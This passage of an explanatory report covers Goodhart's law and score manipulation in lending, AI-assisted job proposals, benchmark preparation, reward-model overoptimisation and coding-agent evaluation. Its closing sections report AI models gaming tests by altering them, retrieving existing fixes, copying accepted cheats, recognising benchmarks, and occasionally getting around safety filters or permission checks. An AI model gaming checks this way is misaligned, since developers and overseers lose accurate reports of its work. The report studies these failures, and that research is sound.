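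This is good evidence that unequal ability did more damage than a common shift, though it isn't a fully independent test. The researchers had to choose how much of the measured variation in ability to treat as real, and they monitored the results during the experiment. They kept their initial choice in all but one week, and a slightly lower value would have ranked the rules even better.

The model ranked rules much better than it predicted the size of the damage. It predicted that the naive rules' error under disclosure would be $7.78, but it was $4.64. This prediction depends so heavily on a few exceptional manipulators that a small mistake about them can change it greatly. For the manipulation-aware rules, which gave less weight to easily manipulated behaviours, the prediction was only 11 cents too low.

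An evaluator may be able to choose a good rule with only rough cost estimates. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for a given reward. The costs implied by their guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, for income, the predicted error under disclosure was only 5 cents higher with a rule based on the guesses than with one based on the measured costs, and 23 cents lower than with a naive rule. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

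## When AI makes manipulation cheaper

Applicants used to have to study a job advert and write a cover letter tailored to it. ChatGPT and similar language models do both in seconds. In both the Hennessy–Goodhart model and strategic classification, such AI lowers the cost of manipulation, and an evaluator can calculate how a given fall in cost will affect a score.

### If costs fall equally for everyone

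Under quadratic absolute costs, the Goodhart bias is Σβ̂ⱼ²/c, so halving c doubles the bias and quadruples its contribution to mean squared error. With a cutoff, halving the cost per unit doubles an agent's reach. The table applies these results to two earlier examples, the linear score with slopes of 2 and 1 and the 0–10 scale on which agents are qualified at 6.

| Cost of manipulation | Linear score: bias | Linear score: cost per agent | Errors if the cutoff stays at 6 | Best cutoff | Social burden at best cutoff |
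|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.25 | 0.63 | 20% | 8 | 0.5 |
| Half | 2.50 | 1.25 | 40% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Two-fifths | 3.13 | 1.56 | 50% | 11 | 1.2 |

Agents spend more on manipulation when it gets cheaper. Under the linear score, halving c leads each agent to change its features twice as much, which doubles its total cost. Under the cutoff, the evaluator has to set a higher pass mark, so a larger number of qualified agents have to incur manipulation costs to reach it. The effect on the linear score is smaller if costs rise more steeply, and at γ = 3, halving c increases the bias by only 41%.

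If AI makes manipulation easier for everyone to the same degree, accuracy doesn't have to fall, because the evaluator can subtract more from scores or raise the cutoff further. But an evaluator who keeps using the old correction will predict too high.

The evaluator also needs room to raise the cutoff. If 10 is the highest possible report, nobody can reach a cutoff of 11, so the best available cutoff is 10, which wrongly accepts the 10% of agents between 5 and 6. Relative costs have a similar limit. With c = 8, the evaluator could reproduce the clean slope of −1.5 on company debt, but with c = 4, no posted slope can reproduce a slope below −1.

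### If AI helps some agents more than others

Making manipulation easier does more lasting damage if it widens the differences in agents' gaming ability. In the earlier linear example with unequal gaming ability, the clean slope is 1 and true values have a variance of 1. Suppose half the agents start with a gaming ability of 0 and half with 2.

| Effect of AI | Abilities of the two halves | Average overprediction under the clean rule | Variation in true values that a refitted score cannot explain |
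|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 2 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Doubles everyone's ability | 0 and 4 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Takes the weaker half partway | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Brings the weaker half level | 2 and 2 | 2.0 | 0% |

AI increases the bias in every case, but the information loss depends only on the gap between the two halves. When the gap closes, everyone manipulates equally and lowering the intercept corrects the score, as it did for Gamba and Hennessy's lender. The same is true of cutoffs. In the earlier example where only half the agents could move, doubling the movers' reach raises the lowest error of any simple cutoff from 10% to 20%, while giving everyone a reach of 2 lowers it to zero.

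*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models AI as a boost to a written pitch, such as a cover letter. The quality of the pitch is the sum of the sender's expertise and effort, the boost that sender gets from AI, and random noise. The evaluator knows that AI is available but not how much it helped each sender. Every sender chooses the same effort, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model with quadratic absolute costs.

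Suppose expertise, the boost from AI and the noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the quality of a pitch explains 50% of the variation in expertise. With AI, it explains 33% if the boost is uncorrelated with expertise. If the correlation is −0.5, meaning AI helps non-experts more, it explains 12.5%. If the correlation is +0.5, meaning AI helps experts more, it explains 56%. AI can therefore make a pitch more informative if it helps experts sufficiently more than non-experts.

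Equal help from AI is harmful when a feature is informative only because able people find it easier to produce. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that actions can reveal ability in this way. In the linear example, each agent has a true value that shows in the report even if nobody games. A tailored letter may have no such underlying value, and may reveal ability only because able applicants find tailoring easier and so do more of it. Once AI lets everyone produce the same letter, no shift or re-scaling can recover that information. An evaluator should therefore find out why each feature predicted the outcome before predicting AI's effect on the score.

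### Job applications on a freelance platform

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform introduced its own tool for writing proposals. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade proposals from 0 to 18 on how well they were tailored to the job.

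| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of a five-star result per extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

The weight employers gave each point of tailoring fell by about two-thirds, which a common shift in scores can't explain. If every proposal had improved by the same amount, the spread of scores would have stayed the same, and an employer comparing applicants for one job would have had no reason to give tailoring less weight. The last row is the closest to the check described earlier, in which the evaluator compares scores with later outcomes. Its main weakness is that only hired workers have outcomes.

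Before ChatGPT, tailoring was largely a sign of effort. Workers spent an average of about a minute and a half on each application. Those who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to get five stars. Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, and among these, the ones that took longer scored lower.

Time spent on the application predicted a five-star result almost as well as before, so differences between workers still mattered, but employers could no longer see them in the proposal. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the weaker link between tailoring and results, which is that AI helped weak programmers do good work and so gave employers less reason to look for strong ones.

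The total time spent on applications may also have risen, as the models predict. The average time per application fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes, but the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. These averages imply that the applicants for one job together spent about 68 minutes, up from 43, although some of the extra applicants may have come for other reasons.

#### What the market would lose

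To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model of the pre-ChatGPT market in which workers choose a price and how much effort to put into the proposal, and employers infer ability from what they see. The estimated correlation between tailoring and ability was 0.55. Reputation, country and the other characteristics employers could observe explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

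They then simulated the same market without written proposals. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers also tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when applicants could compete only on price. The total economic loss was about 1%. Workers' gains from the market fell by about 4%, while employers were hardly affected, because lower wages roughly made up for the weaker workers they hired.

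This simulation removes all the information in proposals and leaves everything else unchanged, so it is a limiting case, not a measurement of what AI did. Employers on the real platform still paid something for tailoring in 2024.

#### Who gained from the writing tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the launch of the platform's tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. They compared workers whose paid plans gave them access to the tool with workers who had no access, before and after the launch. They measured tailoring more simply, by the words a letter shared with the job advert.

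Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters were better tailored gained less. One standard deviation of earlier skill cut the benefit of access by about half. AI therefore narrowed the gap between good and poor writers who had access. The spread in Galdin and Silbert's later data probably widened partly because many applicants still wrote without the tool.

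After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest, so applicants who wrote their own letters also lost some of the benefit of tailoring. The change was larger among employers who had hired on the platform before. Employers also gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation when choosing whom to contact. Frankel and Kartik's model predicts this kind of shift towards features that are harder to manipulate, but here the shift puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

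Cui and colleagues also found that the chance of a reply rose across the whole range of tailoring, with no threshold. A continuous score therefore models these employers better than a pass mark does, provided the model allows for unequal agents. Their data mostly show what employers believed about the letters, while Galdin and Silbert's five-star results are better evidence that the letters had become less informative. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the few months after the launch.

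#### Experiments with known expertise

In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues measured the information loss more directly, in an experiment where they knew which writers were experts. They asked 343 people to write pitches for jobs or business ideas, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. Each person wrote a pitch unaided and could then improve it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

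ChatGPT improved the pitches but made them more alike, and evaluators' errors rose by 4–9%. ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more than experts, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.072). Among writers from countries where English is not a main language, experts gained more and evaluators became more accurate, as the model predicts for a positive correlation. Writers always produced the ChatGPT version second, so some of the improvement may have come from having another try.

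Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues likewise found, in two field experiments on cover letters, that language models helped weaker applicants most (*Labor Market Signals*, 2026). The better letters didn't win more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. An evaluator who scored the whole letter would have recorded a gain that recruiters, rightly or wrongly, ignored.

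### Developers and AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. The agents here are the developers, who gain attention and customers from a higher score and know in advance what kind of questions to expect. They can train a model on similar questions, or choose general training text that resembles the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way to choose such text, which is to train a classifier to rank documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keep the top 10% of the text.

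In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such methods training on the test task. They distinguish this from contamination, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Training on the test task breaks no rule and requires few resources. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, training on 64,000 examples cut the computing power a model needed to beat random guessing by a factor of about 20.

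#### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Around that time, developers began to report practices that amount to training on the test task. The researchers adjusted for the computing power used in the original training. They then trained every model a little further (fine-tuning) on the same task data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems. The benchmarks included GSM8K, which tests mathematical reasoning, ARC, which has school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

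| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining gaps was large. Models trained with more computing power still did much better after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had not simply made all models equal. The researchers also created a lead artificially by training copies of the older models on the task, then removed it by training both sets of models further.

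The remedy works because the benefit of preparation runs out. Suppose model A would score 50 and model B 55 without preparation, and task training adds 15 points once. If only A's developer has done this training, A leads by 65 to 55, and an evaluator who doesn't know about it cannot correct the ranking. If the evaluator trains both models on the task, A stays at about 65 and B rises to 70. Manipulation is now equal, so both scores are too high but the order is right. This resembles Gamba and Hennessy's fixed-size manipulation more than a model with quadratic costs, in which agents could always manipulate further.

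#### Whether ranks changed

Some models' scores on these benchmarks rose more than others'. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with similar computing power, but afterwards none of the three families stood out. The adjustment also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023, measured as higher scores for the same computing power, to about a sixth of its original size.

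In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) studied how rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks change when every model gets the same training for each benchmark. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

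The new rankings might agree only because fine-tuning hid real differences between models, so Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. The average τ between the rankings on this text and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when the models received the same preparation for each test. No developer could have trained on the new text, so this is good evidence that unequal preparation had distorted the original rankings.

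Both studies support modelling the score as continuous and the agents as unequal, because developers gain from each extra point and had prepared their AI models to different degrees. A pass-fail model would suit cases where a buyer considers only AI models above a minimum score, but neither study tested this.

#### Gaming or real skill?

Some of the extra points may reflect real ability, though this seems to differ between benchmarks. On MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the possible answers and checked which answer each model rated as the most likely continuation of the question. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use that format, newer models had no significant lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't appear to have more knowledge. Their lead depended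 on the question format, which also suggests that memorised test questions were not its main cause.

GSM8K is harder to interpret. A model that has practised on mathematics problems may also be better at the mathematics its users need, so some of the 19-point lead may not be Goodhart bias. An evaluator who plans to use a model as it is should test it in that state, on tasks close to the intended use. If the evaluator plans to train the model further, the candidates should be compared after the same preparation.

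That preparation isn't always possible, because many benchmarks no longer come with training data and some companies make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a partial solution, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't need a benchmark's training data. The method made the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, much more similar.

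*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that models have often seen public benchmark tasks during training. This contamination needs a different remedy, because practising on similar questions would not remove the answers a model has memorised or give them to its competitors. An evaluator who suspects contamination should write new questions and keep them private until every model has taken the test.

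## When an AI system is optimised against the score

When a developer trains an AI model on a score, training changes the AI model's behaviour in whatever way raises the score. The developer is then the evaluator, and the AI model and its training process together are the agent. The situation resembles the Hennessy–Goodhart model if the score is a number, and strategic classification if the score is a set of tests that the AI model passes or fails.

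### Reward models and the KL penalty

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers therefore show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. That score is a proxy for people's judgement.

Developers use the reward in two main ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model in many small steps so that high-reward responses become more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

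A reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it learned from, so developers often charge the language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The charge is λ·KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the new model's responses, of

log(new probability of the response / starting probability)

KL is 0 if the model has not changed. If the trained model always gives a response that the starting model gave 1% of the time, KL is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Best-of-n sampling has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 5.9 nats.

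### The KL penalty as a quadratic cost

The KL penalty can work exactly like the manipulation cost in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. The comparison below is original to this report, though each step in the calculation is standard.

Suppose each response has measurable features x, such as its length and the number of sources it cites. Across the starting model's responses, x follows a bell-shaped distribution N(μ, Σ), where μ lists the averages and Σ the variances and covariances. The reward is w·x, the weighted sum of the features. The developer maximises

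E[w·x] − λ·KL

The solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(w·x/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For a bell curve, this moves the centre by Σw/λ and leaves the spread unchanged. The average reward rises by

w′Σw/λ

The KL between two bell curves with the same spread depends only on how far apart their centres are. Here it is w′Σw/(2λ²), so the penalty is

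λ·KL = w′Σw/(2λ)

This is half the rise in reward, just as agents with quadratic costs spend half of what they gain. If the features are uncorrelated, the two models match term by term:

| | Hennessy and Goodhart, quadratic cost | Reward with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the feature | β | w |
| Cost parameter | c | λ / variance |
| Change in the feature | β/c | w · variance / λ |
| Rise in the score | β²/c | w² · variance / λ |
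| Cost | β²/(2c) | w² · variance / (2λ) |

With weights of 2 and 1, variances of 1 and λ = 4, the reward rises by 1.25 and the penalty is 0.625, the same figures as in the earlier example with slopes of 2 and 1.

The cost parameter shows that the easiest features to move are those that already vary widely in the starting model's responses. A feature can also move because it is correlated with a rewarded one. If longer responses tend to cite more sources, a reward for length alone also raises the number of citations. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, by contrast, agents never change a feature with a slope of zero.

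Combining the formulas for the reward and KL eliminates λ:

rise in reward = √(2 · KL · w′Σw)

Doubling the rise in reward therefore takes four times the KL.

#### What happens to true value

If the true value of a response is v·x, optimisation changes it by v′Σw/λ. In the example, if only the first feature affects true value, with a weight of 2, true value rises by 1 while the reward rises by 1.25, so the reward overstates the improvement by 0.25. This is the earlier case in which effort partly improves the outcome, and the overstatement has the same form as the bias (β − κ)β/c.

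Hennessy and Goodhart's remedy would be to subtract 0.25 from every reward. That makes the reported average accurate but doesn't improve the responses, because training favours the same ones when every reward falls by the same amount. A developer who wants better responses has to change the weights.

In this Gaussian version, true value changes by a constant fraction of the rise in reward:

v′Σw / w′Σw

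The fraction is 0.8 in the example, whatever the penalty. It is also the slope from regressing true value on reward across the starting model's responses, so a developer could measure it on clean data and use it to forecast the effect of any amount of optimisation. As λ falls, true value either keeps rising or keeps falling, so this version cannot produce a rise followed by a fall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same fraction differently. They keep only cases in which the proxy exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold. If the goal and the error are both Gaussian and the error varies less than the goal, the goal rises without limit among the remaining cases, but its correlation with the proxy shrinks to zero. They call this benign because selecting on the proxy still helps, even though the proxy gets worse at ranking the cases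 that remain.

### Why true value can rise and then fall

Real reward models do not perform this well. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models. Having people judge every response would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true value. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

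The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is entirely lost once KL reaches four times its value at the peak. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, this happens at about 7.4 times the value at the peak.

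Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000. The formula therefore predicted how the score would degrade beyond the data used to choose it, which is rare in this field. But it predicts the curve only for a given proxy and method. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so KL doesn't measure optimisation on the same scale for both methods.

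The proxy reward eventually grew roughly in line with √KL, as the Gaussian calculation predicts, though a straight line extrapolated poorly. The calculation fails for the gold reward, which fell as the proxy rose. Gao and colleagues point out that this could never happen if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, in which a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary responses but not among extremely long ones.

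#### A curved outcome

A small change to the Gaussian calculation shows how this can happen. Take one feature with a starting average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let true value be

x − kx²/2

More of the feature helps at first and harms later. A linear regression on the starting model's responses gives a slope of exactly 1, so the developer rewards x. Optimisation then raises the average of x by √(2·KL), and true value changes by

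√(2·KL) − k·KL = d(√2 − kd)

This is the best-of-n formula, with α = √2 and β = k. With k = 0.5:

| Penalty λ | KL | Rise in reward | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | −1.25 |

The costs are still quadratic and the developer knows them exactly. But Hennessy and Goodhart also assume that one linear equation links features to outcomes everywhere, including where optimisation moves the features, and that assumption fails. Clean data can't reveal this if few of the starting model's responses lie far enough out. The calculation doesn't prove that curvature caused the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and it doesn't reproduce the logarithm in their formula for reinforcement learning.

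#### How far to optimise

In the curved example, the developer can do well by choosing λ = 0.5 and stopping at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted roughly like stopping training early, because the gold reward in their experiments depended on how far the model had moved, not on the penalty used. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The right stopping point depends partly on how much the reward model has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models a developer who chooses among responses whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It proves two upper limits on the gain in true reward. The first is σ√(2·KL), which the Gaussian calculation reaches exactly when the reward equals true value. The second grows only with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons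 in the training data.

They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The highest gold reward each proxy could achieve followed the √(log M) curve closely, though a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The extra data would also justify at most about 6 more nats of optimisation, since log 500 is about 6.2.

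Fresh data help more if they come from the model's new behaviour. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. They calculate that the final gold reward would be higher by βd·log k if α and β stayed the same. The earlier sections also discuss retraining, but here it makes the score more accurate on the responses the model now gives. They did not test this calculation, in which the loss from ordinary noise stays the same.

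Later work suggests that the rise and fall is general but that the peak is hard to predict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares three language models trained without a penalty for moving away from their starting behaviour. One of them over-optimised severely at a KL that did the other two no immediate harm. A developer therefore can't reuse one model's safe KL budget for another, and has to find the peak by having people judge samples during training.

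### Rare, extreme errors

The Gaussian calculation also assumes that very large errors in the reward are extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. They prove that with such errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence while its responses are no better than before.

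Suppose the reward exceeds true value by more than t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response per million. If training raises that rate to one in 100, the average reward rises by at least about 10. The KL divergence from the original model is about 0.08 nats, because 99% of the model's behaviour is essentially unchanged. With a Gaussian reward whose standard deviation is 1, the same rise would take 50 nats.

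| Error that training makes more common | Starting probability | New probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

In each row, the average reward rises by at least about 10. More extreme errors take less KL divergence to exploit, whereas Hennessy and Goodhart assume that each further unit of manipulation costs more than the last. Under heavy tails, a stronger KL penalty may not help, because the worst behaviour requires hardly any KL divergence.

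The theorem shows that such behaviour exists but doesn't show that training will produce it. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, and the scores mostly appeared light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with exceptionally high rewards. The best input they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Results could differ for larger or newer reward models.

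Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The curved example shows why independence matters. Its error, kx²/2, is light-tailed, but true value still falls because both depend on the same feature.

The other formal versions of Goodhart's law are consistent with this account. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi add that the relationship between the error and the goal can matter just as much. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so optimising the proxy drives the goal towards its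 minimum, and faster when the error has a lighter tail.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, focus on the optimiser's capability instead. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than one that ignores it, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. They also prove that a less capable agent can still gain from the same proxy. Hennessy and Goodhart's model has no such reversal, because their agents' manipulation never affects the outcome.

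Kwa and colleagues note that a developer can rule out the worst case they describe by capping the reward. A pass–fail test already caps the reward, but a model may still be able to pass without doing the work.

### Passing tests without solving the task

Coding agents are AI models that read, edit and run software. Developers often train and evaluate them by running automated tests on the agents' code, and count code that passes as a solution. An agent can also pass by writing code that handles only the tested cases, by altering the tests or by finding someone else's solution. Researchers call this reward hacking.

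The damage to scores can be large. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the evaluation group METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, a measure of the length of task it can complete, at between 11.3 and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on one benchmark had retrieved an existing fix. The model's score dropped sharply after Cursor blocked access to the fixes. This drop is better evidence of the damage than the 63% figure, because the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway.

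#### Who games, and how far

The cutoff model predicts that agents who can pass honestly won't game the score. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found this pattern among recent coding models. They rarely looked for an existing answer on easy tasks, but more of them did so on harder tasks. They typically began with honest work and started searching once it stalled. Gui had removed the answers from the test environment, so the study measures only attempts to find them.

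But in the cutoff model, agents far below the pass mark don't game the score either, because reaching the mark would take too much effort. The coding agents tried to game the score most often on the hardest problems. This makes sense if copying an answer takes about the same effort however hard the problem is.

With such a cost, demanding more from the same tests no longer helps unless it also makes cheating harder. On the 0–10 scale, suppose a single cheat costs 1 and takes any agent past any cutoff. Passing is worth 2, so everyone below the cutoff cheats, wherever the evaluator puts it. The evaluator's best rule is then to reject everyone, including the 40% who are qualified.

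#### Rates when honest work must fail

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the written task. A correct solution fails these tests, so every pass is a cheat. The researchers told agents to follow the task description and not to modify the tests. GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, still passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real software projects, but 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

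Models from 2026 still game the score. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20% with instructions not to cheat. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had rates of 45% without those instructions and 37.5% with them.

These figures don't show how often models cheat in everyday work, because the tasks can't be passed honestly. Rates in ordinary use are far lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the most common kind of misaligned behaviour OpenAI tracked appeared in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, a model got around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish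 the user's task. The two companies counted different things, so their rates can't be compared. To forecast damage to a score, an evaluator needs to know both how often a model cheats when honest work fails and on what share of tasks honest work fails.

#### Conditions that change the rate

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained one faulty test. Some agents worked alone and others could see a record of their teammates' work. The table combines some of Vaid's results with results from ImpossibleBench:

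| Change in conditions | Model | Cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| A sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record, instead of only honest work | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 94% |

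None of these changes made the tests easier or harder to pass. Strategic classification can explain the fourth row, because agents learn the rule from the extra sentence. It can partly explain the last row, because a teammate's cheat supplies working code and so reduces the effort of cheating. But in another of Vaid's experiments, showing agents an anonymous working cheat raised the rate only from 7% to 20%.

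The first three rows fit less easily. Stricter instructions don't change which code passes. We could treat them as raising the agent's cost of cheating, but that cost would then depend on wording, so the evaluator couldn't treat it as fixed and known in advance. The evaluator can also make use of this dependence, because rewriting an instruction takes much less work than redesigning a test.

The effects of limiting access to the tests are closer to what the cutoff model would suggest. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance and blocked one way of cheating, but left others open.

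### Are AI optimisers closer to exact best response?

Best-of-n sampling comes very close to an exact best response. It computes the reward of every candidate and picks the highest, without the misreading or wasted effort that makes people's responses noisy. Reinforcement learning is less exact because it improves gradually and may stop before it reaches the optimum. Even so, the training process receives the actual score for each attempt, which a loan applicant almost never does.

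After training ends, a model may carry habits from training into tasks where they are not rewarded. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and the record showed these rejections. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in that experiment, 59 cheated anyway, though an agent seeking only acceptance would have had little reason to. Gui argues that models learn to look for answers in training environments that leak them. That would explain the cheating, but Vaid's study did not vary how the models were trained.

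AI models with the same means of cheating also behave differently. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see a teammate's cheat that worked and had been accepted, it reported the faulty test, though it plainly could have copied the code. Frankel and Kartik define gaming ability to include motivation, so a theoretical model whose agents differ in gaming ability can allow for this. But it can't predict which AI models will behave well, and their ranking may change with the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

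The assumption that agents know the rule may be becoming more accurate. Snorkel AI (2026), which maintains a coding benchmark, found signs that Claude Fable 5 recognised it was taking a benchmark in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. In those trials, the agents also tended to look for leaked solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. An evaluator who relies on a model's written reasoning will miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

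The assumption of a fixed list of features holds less well. Hennessy and Goodhart's evaluator knows every feature that agents can change and what each change costs. A coding agent can change anything it has access to, including things the evaluator never thought of as inputs to the score. Zhong and colleagues found ways of cheating that didn't break the instruction against modifying the tests but still defeated the tests' purpose. An evaluator can't assign a cost to a method that nobody has thought of, and clean data contain no examples of it. By reading a sample of successful attempts, the evaluator can find such methods and then estimate how many of the passes they account for.
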